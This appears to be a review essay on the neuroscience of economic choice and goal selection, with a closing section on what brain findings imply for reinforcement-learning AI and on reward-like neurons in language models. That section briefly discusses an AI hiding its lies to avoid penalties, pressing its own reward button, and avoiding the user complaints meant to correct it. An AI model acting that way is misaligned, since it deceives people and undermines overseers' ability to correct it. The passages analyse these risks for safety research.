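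*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, a later paper from the same laboratory, found that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison without changing the values of the offers. Together, these results are good evidence that the region influences monkeys' choices between juices. Experiments with juice cannot support Padoa-Schioppa's much broader suggestion, in WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020), that the same circuit underlies "all sorts of choices people make", including whom to marry.

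The results from rodents conflict. Gardner and colleagues silenced parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats without changing such choices, but silencing the outer part impaired them in mice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* found the same groups of neurons as in monkeys, but the neurons represented the options by location instead of by type of juice. A mouse's orbitofrontal cortex may therefore compare places or movements. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum to choose. Goal-directed lever pressing also depends on the dorsomedial striatum. Activity in the two regions was very similar, which would be surprising if one of them compared the options alone.

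Some of the conflict may come from differences in how familiar the options were. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly. They consider whether its main function is to make predictions. That would fit Miller and colleagues' finding that silencing it in rats disrupted learning more than choice, but it does not easily explain why a current in the same area in monkeys shifts a choice already under way.

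### The case against a value signal

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can compute values on a common scale when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. An animal can choose without computing such values. Suppose a person choosing between two flats takes the larger one if the rents differ by less than 30 euros, and the cheaper one otherwise. Flat X costs 500 euros and has 30 square metres, Y costs 520 and has 36, and Z costs 540 and has 42. This person prefers Y to X and Z to Y, but also X to Z. No set of values could produce these preferences, because X would have to be worth both less and more than Z.

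People seem to use such shortcuts. Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which people could uncover the features of several options one at a time. They tended to compare all the options on one feature before turning to the next, whereas someone computing each option's value would be expected to finish examining one option before starting another.

The neural evidence can also be interpreted in other ways. In an early study, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Those neurons may have signalled which option the monkey preferred, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. However, in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that neurons'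 responses to a juice typically stayed the same when they varied which juices the monkey could choose between. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this result but argue that most studies have found responses that depend on the alternatives. Neurons adjusting to the range of values could explain many of those responses, so this part of the dispute remains unresolved.

A neuron that only identifies an option can also appear to encode value, because most experiments use few options. Suppose a neuron responds to three options with three different strengths unrelated to value. Those strengths have six equally likely orders. One rises with value and another falls with it, so a third of such neurons would seem to encode value. With four options, the share drops to one in twelve. This possibility is worth taking seriously because some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better options, some fire less, and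 most show no relation to value. It is less of a concern for the juice experiments described above, which combined two juices in many different amounts.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value as a quantity, their response to an unfamiliar pair of pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should match their response to a single picture that promises 0.2 millilitres. There would be no reason to expect this match if the neurons only recognised pictures. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this test.

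They propose instead that animals learn directly which action to favour. In an actor–critic system, the actor's preferences need not reflect how good each action is. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, training may end with preferences of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent then gets as much juice as possible, but its preferences don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

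An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people sometimes store an option's value relative to the alternative they learned it with. People learned which of two options won money more often, and separately which of two others lost money less often. They then chose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, and tended to choose the one that lost money. If the first paid one euro a quarter of the time and the second cost one euro a quarter of the time, they would be worth +0.25 and −0.25 euros on average. The choice makes sense if people had stored each option as the better or worse of its pair, but not if they had stored its value in euros.

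This is strong evidence against a common scale for options that people learn about in fixed pairs. It is less relevant to a monkey choosing between two known juices whose amounts change on every trial, because stored preferences for particular pictures would be of little use there. The stimulation results do not settle whether the brain uses a common scale, because the experimenters inferred the rise in value from the monkeys' choices, and a current that only made the monkey more inclined to take one juice would produce the same choices. Outcome devaluation doesn't settle it either, because a rat that avoids grain after a meal of grain must know that it no longer wants grain, but need not know how many grain pellets a sucrose pellet is worth.

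### Competition in several regions at once

Even if the brain uses values, it does not have to compare them in one place. In 2007 Paul Cisek proposed that the brain prepares several actions at once, and that these compete as information about their likely results comes in. A person reaching for one of two cups would begin to plan both movements before choosing either. Laurence Hunt and Benjamin Hayden (2017) extended this idea to regions from the frontal cortex to the motor system. They proposed that many regions carry out a similar competition over different aspects of the options, and continually influence one another until they converge on one option.

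A small example shows how this could work. One region compares how two options taste and favours option A by 1. Another compares the effort they take and favours B by 4. Each region adds half of the other's current preference to its own evidence. If we count preferences for A as positive, the two regions settle when

taste region = 1 + (0.5 × effort region)

effort region = −4 + (0.5 × taste region)

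The solution is about −1.3 for the taste region and −4.7 for the effort region. Both now favour B, although the taste region initially favoured A and neither region added up a total value for either option. An experimenter who recorded from either region late in the process would find a signal that reflects the choice and probably correlates with value.

Hayden and Niv compare this process to a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind, but a scout typically checks only three or four and judges even those badly. If the site seems good enough, the scout advertises it to other bees. Sites with more supporters attract more, and one eventually wins. The swarm often chooses well even though no bee knows the full value of any site.

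The stimulation and silencing results do not clearly favour either view. Disturbing a central region should change the choice, but so should disturbing one of several competing regions, because the effect should spread to the others. The best evidence for central comparison is that orbitofrontal neurons signalled the chosen juice before the monkey could plan a movement. This rules out a competition between movements alone in that task, but several regions could still compete by comparing the goods first. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* notes that neurons in numerous regions represent the values of offered and chosen goods.

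### Choice signals before a mouse moves

If options compete across many brain regions, activity in many of those regions should predict the animal's choice before it acts. For the brain-wide map, the International Brain Laboratory looked for such activity in the last 100 milliseconds before the mouse began to turn the wheel. Neither the wheel nor the patch on the screen had moved yet, so the activity could not be a response to feeling or seeing them move.

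| Analysis | Regions that distinguished a coming left turn from a right turn | Compared trials with the same patch position and expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 172 of 201 | No |
| Single neurons | 120 of 201 | Yes |
| Population trajectories | 115 of 201 | Yes |

The last column matters because the mice usually chose correctly, so a region that registered only the patch's location would still predict the choice quite well. Some of the 172 regions may have passed for this reason. The other two analyses compared left and right turns made after the same patch, and still found signals in more than half of the regions.

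Within those regions, though, the signal was sparse. Only about 4% of all neurons responded to the coming choice, which would be around 2,500 of those in the main analyses. That was still eight times the share that responded to the side of the patch. The signals were strongest in the midbrain, the hindbrain and the cerebellum, and relatively weak across much of the cortex. They were especially strong in the gigantocellular reticular nucleus, a brainstem structure that researchers usually associate with movement.

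Some of the earliest signals appeared almost simultaneously in part of the thalamus and in several areas at the back and side of the cortex. Later signals appeared across a wider set of regions. Past activity in one region often helped to predict activity in another, mostly in both directions. This is what one would expect if regions influence each other until they settle, but a third region that drives both could produce the same pattern.

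### Expectations from earlier trials

The wheel task also let researchers trace how memory influences choice. After the first 90 trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. Mice took about 5 to 10 trials to adjust. When the patch was invisible, they earned water on 58.7% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing and 80% for a mouse that always knew the favoured side.

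A good decision-maker combines this expectation with what it sees. Suppose the left side is favoured, and the mouse sees a faint pattern that is twice as likely if the patch is on the right. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the patch is on the left as

(0.8 × 1) ÷ ((0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 2)) = 0.67

The mouse should therefore turn the wheel as if the patch were on the left, despite what it sees. If the patch were clearer, the visual evidence would outweigh the expectation.

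A companion study by Charles Findling and colleagues (2025) found that at least 20% to 30% of brain regions encode the mouse's expectation, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *New Brain Map Shows How Decisions Emerge Across the Brain*. These regions included the part of the thalamus that first receives signals from the eyes, the primary visual cortex, the motor cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The team argues that this fits a model in which regions pass expectations back and forth in loops better than one in which only decision-making areas use them.

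The share of regions that carried the expectation is far smaller than the share in which activity differed with reward, so the expectation is harder to dismiss as a signal that spreads throughout the brain. But mice that expect the patch on the left may also look left or shift their posture, and these habits could affect activity even in early visual regions. Finding the expectation in the visual thalamus doesn't show that the mouse uses it there.

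### Do the recordings rule out a small circuit?

The International Brain Laboratory concludes that its data rule out any model in which "only a limited set of systems subserve" what an animal does. But it also acknowledges that the data cannot show whether the different systems make specific contributions to forming or carrying out the decision. If "subserve" means that the behaviour depends on those systems, this limitation undermines the conclusion. The recordings do rule out a model in which only a few systems carry information about the choice.

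A small circuit could make the decision and then send the result around the brain within the 100 milliseconds the team analysed. Signals of a patch's position reached the visual thalamus about 34 milliseconds after the patch appeared, the primary visual cortex after 42 and a higher visual area after 78, so information can pass through several stages in less than half of those 100 milliseconds. The team lists copies of the motor command among the possible sources of the choice signals.

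Silencing experiments give the small circuit some support. When Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced cortical sites in mice, only those in two areas clearly mattered for the choice. Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) found something similar in monkeys judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in a parietal area called LIP become steadily more active during this judgement, and researchers had long treated them as a model of how the brain decides. But silencing LIP hardly affected the monkeys' accuracy, while silencing a visual area that detects motion severely impaired it.

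However, silencing a region can have no measured effect because other regions take over. Danique Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP on one side of the brain and found that monkeys' choices became biased. The bias faded within the session even though LIP was still silenced, and it shrank over later sessions. An experiment that averaged over whole sessions could have missed it. Also, Zatka-Haas and colleagues could reach only the upper surface of the cortex, while the strongest choice signals in the map lay deep in the brain. The International Brain Laboratory cites evidence from monkeys that one deep structure, the superior colliculus, helps make decisions of this kind.

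The circuit this behaviour depends on probably includes more than the few cortical areas identified by silencing, but fewer than the 115 or more regions that carry a choice signal. To narrow the range, experimenters would have to silence the deep regions one by one and in pairs, because if two regions can replace each other, an animal may lose the ability only when both are silenced.

### Selecting a goal and staying with it

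The mice in these experiments chose between left and right, but their goal was always to get water. Outside the laboratory, an animal also has to decide when to look for water, when to look for food and when to give up. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the brain does this in two phases. In the goal-selection phase, it carefully weighs the advantages and disadvantages of possible goals. In the goal-engaged phase, after it has committed to a goal, it gives much more weight to progress towards that goal than to anything else.

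Suppose a person is choosing between writing a report, with a benefit of 10 and an effort of 7, and playing a card game, with a benefit of 4 and an effort of 2. The person chooses the report because its net benefit is 3, while the game's is 2. An hour later, a friend suggests a walk with a net benefit of 4. If the person were still selecting an option, they would choose the walk. But if being engaged in the report adds 3 to its value because of the progress it offers, its value is now 6 and the person keeps writing. The same mechanism can keep someone playing a card game long after it has stopped being worthwhile.

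O'Reilly and colleagues define a goal as a link between an outcome that matters to the animal, a way to perceive progress towards it, and a plan of action. Hunger alone is therefore not a goal, though it can lead the animal to select one. They suggest that progress releases dopamine in small steps, which reinforces the actions that produced it, and that a lasting lack of progress eventually makes the brain reconsider.

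On one account, the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, together with neighbouring parts of the lower and inner frontal cortex, hold "hot" goals, which carry emotional weight. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, holds "cold" plans and task rules. This division would explain why people change their plans more readily than their goals, and why giving up a goal brings disappointment while changing a plan usually does not. *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex* (Fine and Hayden, 2021) draws the boundary less sharply, describing the whole prefrontal cortex as a hierarchy that promotes or suppresses plans of action, from specific movements up to the selection of goals.

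Planning backwards from a goal could also save computation. With 10 possible actions at each of 5 steps, an animal that plans forwards has 100,000 sequences to consider. If only two actions lead to each state it needs to reach, planning backwards leaves 32. The saving depends on few routes leading to the goal, and an animal that already has a good policy may not need to search at all.

The theory rests on anatomy, a computational model and observations of everyday life, such as children's absorption in building toys, which its proponents call anecdotal. The best later support for the engaged phase comes from an experiment by Eleanor Holton and colleagues (2024), in which people built up progress towards one goal while better alternatives sometimes became available. Participants kept to their goal for too long and paid less attention to the alternatives as they progressed. Those with more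 goal-related activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more committed, while patients with damage there were less committed and did better on the task. The region therefore seems to help people stay with a goal, but the experiment provides less evidence about how they choose one.

### Goals chosen for expected surprise

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a rule for choosing goals that uses mechanisms the brain may already have. In this model, an agent sets its own reward function by picking a goal, and it receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent picks the goal with the highest expected prediction error, which is the sum of the prediction errors it expects on the way, with later ones discounted. If it picked goals by value instead, it would keep returning to whichever one it could reach most easily.

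Write v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on for the agent's value estimates at successive moments, and r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards. If the estimates stay fixed in the meantime, the sum is

(r₀ + γv₁ − v₀) + γ(r₁ + γv₂ − v₁) + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − v₀

Each estimate after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these estimates cancel. The expected prediction error is therefore the value the agent will actually obtain minus the value it expected at the start.

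| Goal | Real value | Agent's estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maze it has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A maze far beyond its ability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A new maze it can learn | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| A maze it overrates | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The agent chooses the new maze. As it learns, its estimate of the maze's value rises to 0.6, the prediction error disappears, and the agent moves on. To stop the agent from ignoring value altogether, Gershman also considers a weighted mixture of value and expected prediction error. With equal weights, the mastered maze scores 0.45 and the new one 0.5. Once the agent has learned the new maze, that maze's score falls to 0.3 and the agent returns to the one it had already mastered.

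The agent doesn't know the real values in the table, which is a problem for this proposal. If its best guess for the new maze is 0.2, it has no reason to expect a better result there. It needs other evidence that it is about to improve, such as recent progress on similar mazes. Gershman accepts that the agent must be able to anticipate its errors and that the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm.

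Several findings fit the idea. People's reported happiness during a gambling game follows their recent prediction errors, and people tend to pick tasks on which they are improving. In one experiment, children asked by an adult to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but those invited to make a game of it more often jumped for one high on the wall. These findings all have other explanations. A child may jump because jumping is fun, and people may choose tasks by how much they are learning, without estimating reward.

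Gershman and O'Reilly's team both think dopamine plays a role in pursuing goals, but they disagree about what initially makes a goal attractive. O'Reilly and colleagues propose a favourable balance of benefit and effort, while Gershman proposes the prospect of doing better than expected. The closest evidence from dopamine neurons comes from monkeys that could choose to learn early how large their next reward would be. The neurons responded more to cues that gave this information than to cues that did not, and the size of the difference predicted how strongly the monkey preferred the informative cues. Gershman notes that the study did not establish that the neurons caused the preference.

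The clearest causal evidence about which goal an animal selects concerns bodily need. When Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues activated hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, the mice used far more of their opportunities to earn food. That experiment changed the need, so it did not test how the frontal cortex or dopamine turns a need into a goal. An experimenter could test this with an animal that is both hungry and thirsty and must commit to either a long route to food or a long route to water. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex or altering dopamine just before the animal commits would test how it selects a goal, and doing the same halfway along the route would test how it persists.

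## What the findings imply for reinforcement-learning designs

Researchers use findings about the brain to support three conclusions about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn and do roughly what people can. Each conclusion depends on an inference that may be wrong.

| Premise about the brain | Conclusion about machines | Step that may fail |
|---|---|---|
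| Animals became intelligent while pursuing rewards such as food | An agent that learns to maximise reward will become generally intelligent | Much of the brain learns without reward, by methods that evolution supplied |
| Dopamine carries several teaching signals | A machine should have several rewards instead of one | Many teaching signals can serve one objective |
| Small innate circuits supply the reward that trains a much larger learner | A machine's safety depends on its reward function | Machines may not learn as the brain does, and an agent may not want what its reward function scores |

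### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. They give the example of a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead thieves. Because its world is complicated, the squirrel needs perception, movement, planning, memory and social skill to maximise even a simple reward. They think many other rewards would have a similar effect. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a company.

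Beyond this claim about what intelligence is for, Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful enough agent, learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment, will acquire general intelligence. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. It learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go without a separate objective for each, and the same method worked in chess. They acknowledge that such examples are far narrower than the natural world and give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

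Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much and that its proponents assert it without specific evidence. He is partly right about the vagueness, since almost any behaviour fits some reward function. Silver and colleagues try to avoid this problem by claiming that intelligence will arise from simple rewards that nobody designed to produce it. Researchers could test this claim by fixing a reward in advance and seeing which abilities an agent acquires.

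The evidence for unrewarded learning is a more serious difficulty. The visual cortex of mice reorganised when they saw new textures without receiving water, and mice without dopamine apparently learned where food was. Silver and colleagues reply that finding patterns and predicting events cannot be enough for intelligence, because neither specifies what an agent should do. They accept that an agent can learn in these ways if this helps it obtain reward later. The texture experiment fits this reply, since mice that had already seen the textures were quicker to learn which corridor contained water.

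Silver and colleagues also count reproductive success as a reward that drove the evolution of intelligence. A defender of their view can therefore argue that natural selection favoured unrewarded learning because animals capable of it found more food and left more offspring.

This reply protects the hypothesis but weakens the conclusion about machines. An animal can learn from food during its life, but it never receives its number of descendants as a teaching signal. Evolution needed enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years to produce brains that learn without reward. Building this ability into a machine would not show that reward alone produces it. Without it, the machine would have to learn the ability from reward, which may take a very long time because one number per moment gives little information about which of a million connections to change. The findings from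 the brain better support the view that reward can set the goals of learning while other signals drive much of it.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that systems trained on human writing and ratings will hit a limit, because developers have used up most of the best data or soon will, and because the data cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They want agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, and to get their reward from those results too. A cooking assistant's reward, for example, might be a person's report of how a cake tasted instead of an expert's opinion of the recipe.

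Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, which achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that learning from reward can go well beyond the human examples it starts from. But a proof checker reliably determines whether a proof is correct, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a clear test. They also say that earlier reinforcement learners failed to move from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems.

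A general-purpose assistant has to serve whatever goal its user chooses, so one proposal replaces the single fixed reward with a reward that a second network builds from measurements of the world. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. It then adjusts how it combines them according to how satisfied the user is.

In a talk reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling about and examining toys, as an example of learning that language models cannot do. Nobody rewards the infant for examining each toy. The infant is clearly learning from experience, but it is learning from reward only if curiosity is an innate reward, which is uncertain.

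### One reward or several?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward could produce some of the abilities on Silver's list, such as learning and imitation. But they object to making the reward a scalar (a single number) and recommend a vector, which has a separate number for each objective, such as speed, safety and fuel.

Part of their case is a mathematical argument that a common way of combining objectives, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results, can rule out good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. Plan A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 4 and 4. A designer who cannot accept a zero on either objective wants C. But if the two weights add up to 1, C always scores 4 and the better of A and B scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot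 pick C.

Adding the two scores causes the problem, and a single number can still work as the reward. If the designer waits until the delivery is over and uses the lower of the two scores, A and B earn 0 and C earns 4. But this reward comes late, so the robot has less to learn from during the delivery.

Their argument about changing goals is stronger. Suppose a self-driving car knows one route that takes 30 minutes and 5 litres of fuel, and another that takes 40 minutes and 3 litres. If it gives each minute a weight of 1 and each litre a weight of 2, the routes total 40 and 46, and the car takes the first because its total is lower. If the weight of a litre rises to 8, the totals become 70 and 64, and it should take the second. A car that stored only the totals has to learn again from new trips, while one that stored minutes and litres separately can switch at once. The rats in the Dead Sea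 salt experiment switched in much the same way when they ran to a lever they had always avoided. However, a car with a scalar reward could also switch if it had a model of each route's time and fuel use, and someone gave it the new weights.

Vamplew and colleagues also cite biology as evidence against a single objective. They argue that animals seek food, water, safety and company, and that none of these represents all the others. The brain may value them on a common scale, but their relative values change with hunger and thirst. This change is weak evidence against a single objective, because in Keramati and Gutkin's theory the values of food and water change in the same way, yet the animal maximises one quantity, the fall in its overall drive.

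Dopamine seems to offer better support. Vamplew and colleagues cite a proposal by Byrnes that dopamine carries three kinds of signal: errors about reward in general, errors about the success of particular movements, and errors that teach a circuit to predict something specific. Later recordings of dopamine responses to threats, repeated actions and neutral cues make such a mixture more plausible. Adam Marblestone, in the magazine *Asterisk*, adds that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre.

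But many teaching signals can serve a single objective, as they do in ordinary artificial networks. Suppose a network's output is 2 too low, and two of its connections carry inputs of 1 and 3. The standard learning rule strengthens them in proportion to 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 3 = 6. A network with a million connections computes a million such corrections, all to reduce the error. Dopamine signals about threats and neutral cues could likewise all help an animal to survive and reproduce.

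Vamplew and colleagues accept much of this. They describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive success, by building animals that pursue many. They also accept that a machine with a scalar reward might develop separate internal rewards, and say that their practical objections do not refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis. But they think it is easier and safer for designers to build in the separate rewards. Silver and Sutton's proposal has a similar two-level structure, with the user's satisfaction at the top and many measurements below it, so the two sides are closer on design than their papers' titles suggest.

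On safety, Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. An agent with separate objectives could explain which trade-off it made, and could ask a person about unfamiliar ones. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety separately from production could recognise that nobody has told it how to weigh the two, and shut down until someone does. This is an advantage, but it covers only the objectives the agent has been given, so an agent with objectives for both pebbles and a clean beach may give no more weight to people than one with an objective for pebbles alone.

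### The reward function as a safety problem

Byrnes starts from the two-part anatomy described earlier, in which the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward that trains most of the brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he argues as follows:

1. The human brain runs a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software.
2. All human desires, including compassion and a sense of justice, come directly or indirectly from its innate reward function.
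3. If programmers build a machine that learns in the same way, its code will have a slot for a reward function, and they can put whatever they like there.
4. With the wrong code in that slot, the machine will not care whether people live or die. Nobody knows what the right code is.

He gives several reasons for the second step. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. The MuZero example shows that a learner of this type needs some reward before it prefers anything, but not how closely its later preferences will follow that reward. The rodent findings are more direct, but going from parenting in mice to justice in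 people is a large extrapolation.

The right code is hard to write. Suppose programmers penalise a machine for lying. They can penalise only the lies that someone catches, so in practice they are penalising it for getting caught. If it tells ten lies and people catch half, it receives five penalties. It can halve that number by telling five lies, or by still telling ten but hiding them well enough that people catch half as many.

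Byrnes complains that AI researchers and neuroscientists study how a reward function trains a learner but mostly ignore what the function should contain. He calls for a field of reward function design. One of its tasks would be to find out how the brain's innate circuits produce compassion, at least in some people some of the time. He acknowledges that the machine's training environment and other design choices matter too.

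Marblestone holds the related view that AI researchers have largely mastered how to arrange networks and make them learn from errors, but have hardly explored which training signals to use. He is especially interested in how innate circuits could reward something as abstract as respect from a colleague, when evolution could not have wired in the concept of a colleague.

Byrnes proposes a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one innate reaction. For example, an innate circuit triggers laughter when a baby senses mild danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning part of the brain and keeps the connections that help it predict the laugh. As the child learns more concepts, the assessor can respond to milder and more abstract threats, such as an awkward remark. The innate circuit can then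 react to a joke without containing any representation of jokes.

Marblestone's best-understood biological example is birdsong. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, which protects the finished song from further change. The urge to copy may be innate, but the bird learns the song it copies, so a biologist who knew only the innate circuits could not say which notes would count as good.

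Marblestone writes that Byrnes's hypotheses are not fully worked out, that testing them would probably take large brain-mapping projects, and that even a perfect understanding of human motives might not transfer to a superintelligent machine. His essay is not independent support for Byrnes, since it presents Byrnes's theory and relies partly on the same atlas data as Chen and Macosko.

Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, among those who would deny that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, evolution may have built some preferences or ways of thinking into the cortex, and the reward function is not the only inherited source of what people want.

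Engineers also don't need to copy the brain. Marblestone writes that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if language models turn out to be sufficient. But Byrnes's main worry also applies to machines that are not brain-like. Silver and Sutton recommend agents that learn from reward over long periods, for reasons that have little to do with the hypothalamus, and any such agent needs a reward function. They acknowledge that these agents would give people fewer chances to intervene. They hope that users' complaints would correct a bad reward function before it did much harm, but accept that this is not guaranteed. The correction would also fail if the agent learned to prevent or avoid the complaints.

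### Does a trained agent want its reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that we should not expect an agent trained by reward to want reward. In the training he considers, reward strengthens the computations that led to the agent's most recent action. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts litter in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendency to notice litter and carry it to bins. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but nothing has yet made it want to press the button.

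In the simplest case, the expected strengthening of an action is the chance that the agent tries it multiplied by the reward it brings. If the robot bins litter half the time for a reward of 1, the expected strengthening is 0.5. If the robot could get a reward of 100 by pressing the button itself but never tries, it is 0. One accidental press could strengthen that action, so the robot's goals depend on what happens during training as well as on the reward function.

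The behaviour of animals and people provides some support for Turner. A rat's habits, for example, reflect past rewards and not what the food is worth to it today. People who know that a drug would be intensely rewarding often avoid it for that reason.

The argument is weaker for an agent that plans. Silver and Sutton suggest giving agents a model of the world that predicts the reward each plan will bring. Such an agent could foresee the result of pressing the button without having pressed it, and might choose to press it. Whether an agent pursues its reward therefore depends on its design.

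Turner's objection leaves the reward function important but adds to the designer's task. The designer has to work out what the function will reward and also predict what the agent will come to want as a result. Byrnes also distinguishes the reward function from an agent's goals.

### Language models: prediction first, then reward

Developers train a language model in two main stages. It first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast amount of mostly human text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it using rewards from people's ratings or from automatic checks, such as a test of whether an answer to a maths problem is correct.

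Language-model training resembles learning in the brain in combining prediction with reward, but prediction plays a different role. A mouse's visual cortex can learn what a corridor looks like, but the mouse still has to find out where to lick. A language model can output the word it predicts, so its prediction is also an action. Byrnes regards this direct step from observation to behaviour as unlike anything in biology. It also explains how a language model can act sensibly before it has received any reward, which MuZero cannot do. Animals learn from prediction and reward together throughout life, while Marblestone points out that a language model's stored knowledge stays fixed once training ends.

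Byrnes argues that language models owe most of their abilities to imitation, and that this is why they tend to follow instructions in a common-sense way. A coding model asked to remove memory leaks from a file usually won't delete all the code, although he allows that it sometimes might. An agent trained mainly by reward would have no human pattern to follow, so he thinks the good behaviour of language models is little evidence of how such an agent would behave. He also thinks that imitation keeps language models from working out things far beyond what people already know.

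Silver and Sutton put more weight on the second stage, reinforcement learning. Besides AlphaProof, they cite DeepSeek, which reported in 2025 that its model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when given the right incentives, without being shown how to solve the problems. Neither essay measures how much each stage contributes, which probably varies with the task and is changing as developers use more reinforcement learning. If the second stage is becoming more important, Byrnes's argument implies that the safety benefits of imitation are shrinking.

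### "Dopamine neurons" in a language model

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that language models contain a small number of "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". A neuron here is one number in the long list of numbers that a layer of the model passes on. They chose the names by analogy with the brain. To find the dopamine neurons, they proceeded as follows:

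1. Divide a model's answer to a maths problem into paragraphs.
2. From the end of each paragraph, let the model finish the answer several times. The share of correct answers is the value at that point.
3. Calculate the prediction error for each paragraph. If 30% of the answers were correct before a paragraph and 80% after it, the error is +0.5, ignoring the discount.
4. Train a probe, a small separate network, to predict this error from the model's neurons, using only paragraphs with an error above 0.3 or below −0.3.
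5. Remove the neurons on which the probe relies least, and test whether it still works.

The probe predicted the error about as well after losing most of its inputs, so a small share of the neurons was enough. One neuron peaked when the model found a key step in a problem and dipped when it made a logical mistake. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems when they wrote four versions of each paragraph and the probe picked the best, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

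In addition to testing prediction, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning depends on its value neurons. In a model that normally solved 75.2% of the problems, they set the top 1% of these neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Recall of facts, which they tested in only one of the layers, changed little. They call this evidence preliminary. The chosen neurons may overlap with those that carry unusually large numbers, and removing these could disrupt the model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward.

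Question length complicates the evidence for value neurons, much as licking does in mice. Xu and colleagues tested how well the neurons predicted, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the neurons scored 0.67 on average. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the four models it did better than the neurons on both sets of problems. A neuron that tracked only how long or hard a question looks could therefore be mistaken for a value neuron.

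| | Dopamine neuron in the midbrain | "Dopamine neuron" in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A cell that releases a chemical | One number in a layer's output |
| What it follows | Reward compared with expectation, among other things | Changes in the chance of a correct answer |
| Where the signal goes | To many regions through a branching fibre | To later layers, along with all the other numbers |
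| Role in learning | Changes synapses, at least in the striatum | Unknown; the connections stay fixed while the model answers |

The model thus resembles the brain in having the signal, but not in how the signal is used. Xu and colleagues have good evidence that the model contains a prediction-error signal and weaker evidence that it needs its value neurons. They have not shown that either kind of neuron trains the model. A model might track its progress simply because this helps it predict the next words, since people write differently when a proof is working than when it has gone wrong. Researchers could check this by looking for the same neurons in a model before and after reinforcement learning. If the neurons are already there beforehand, they came from learning to predict text rather than from reward.

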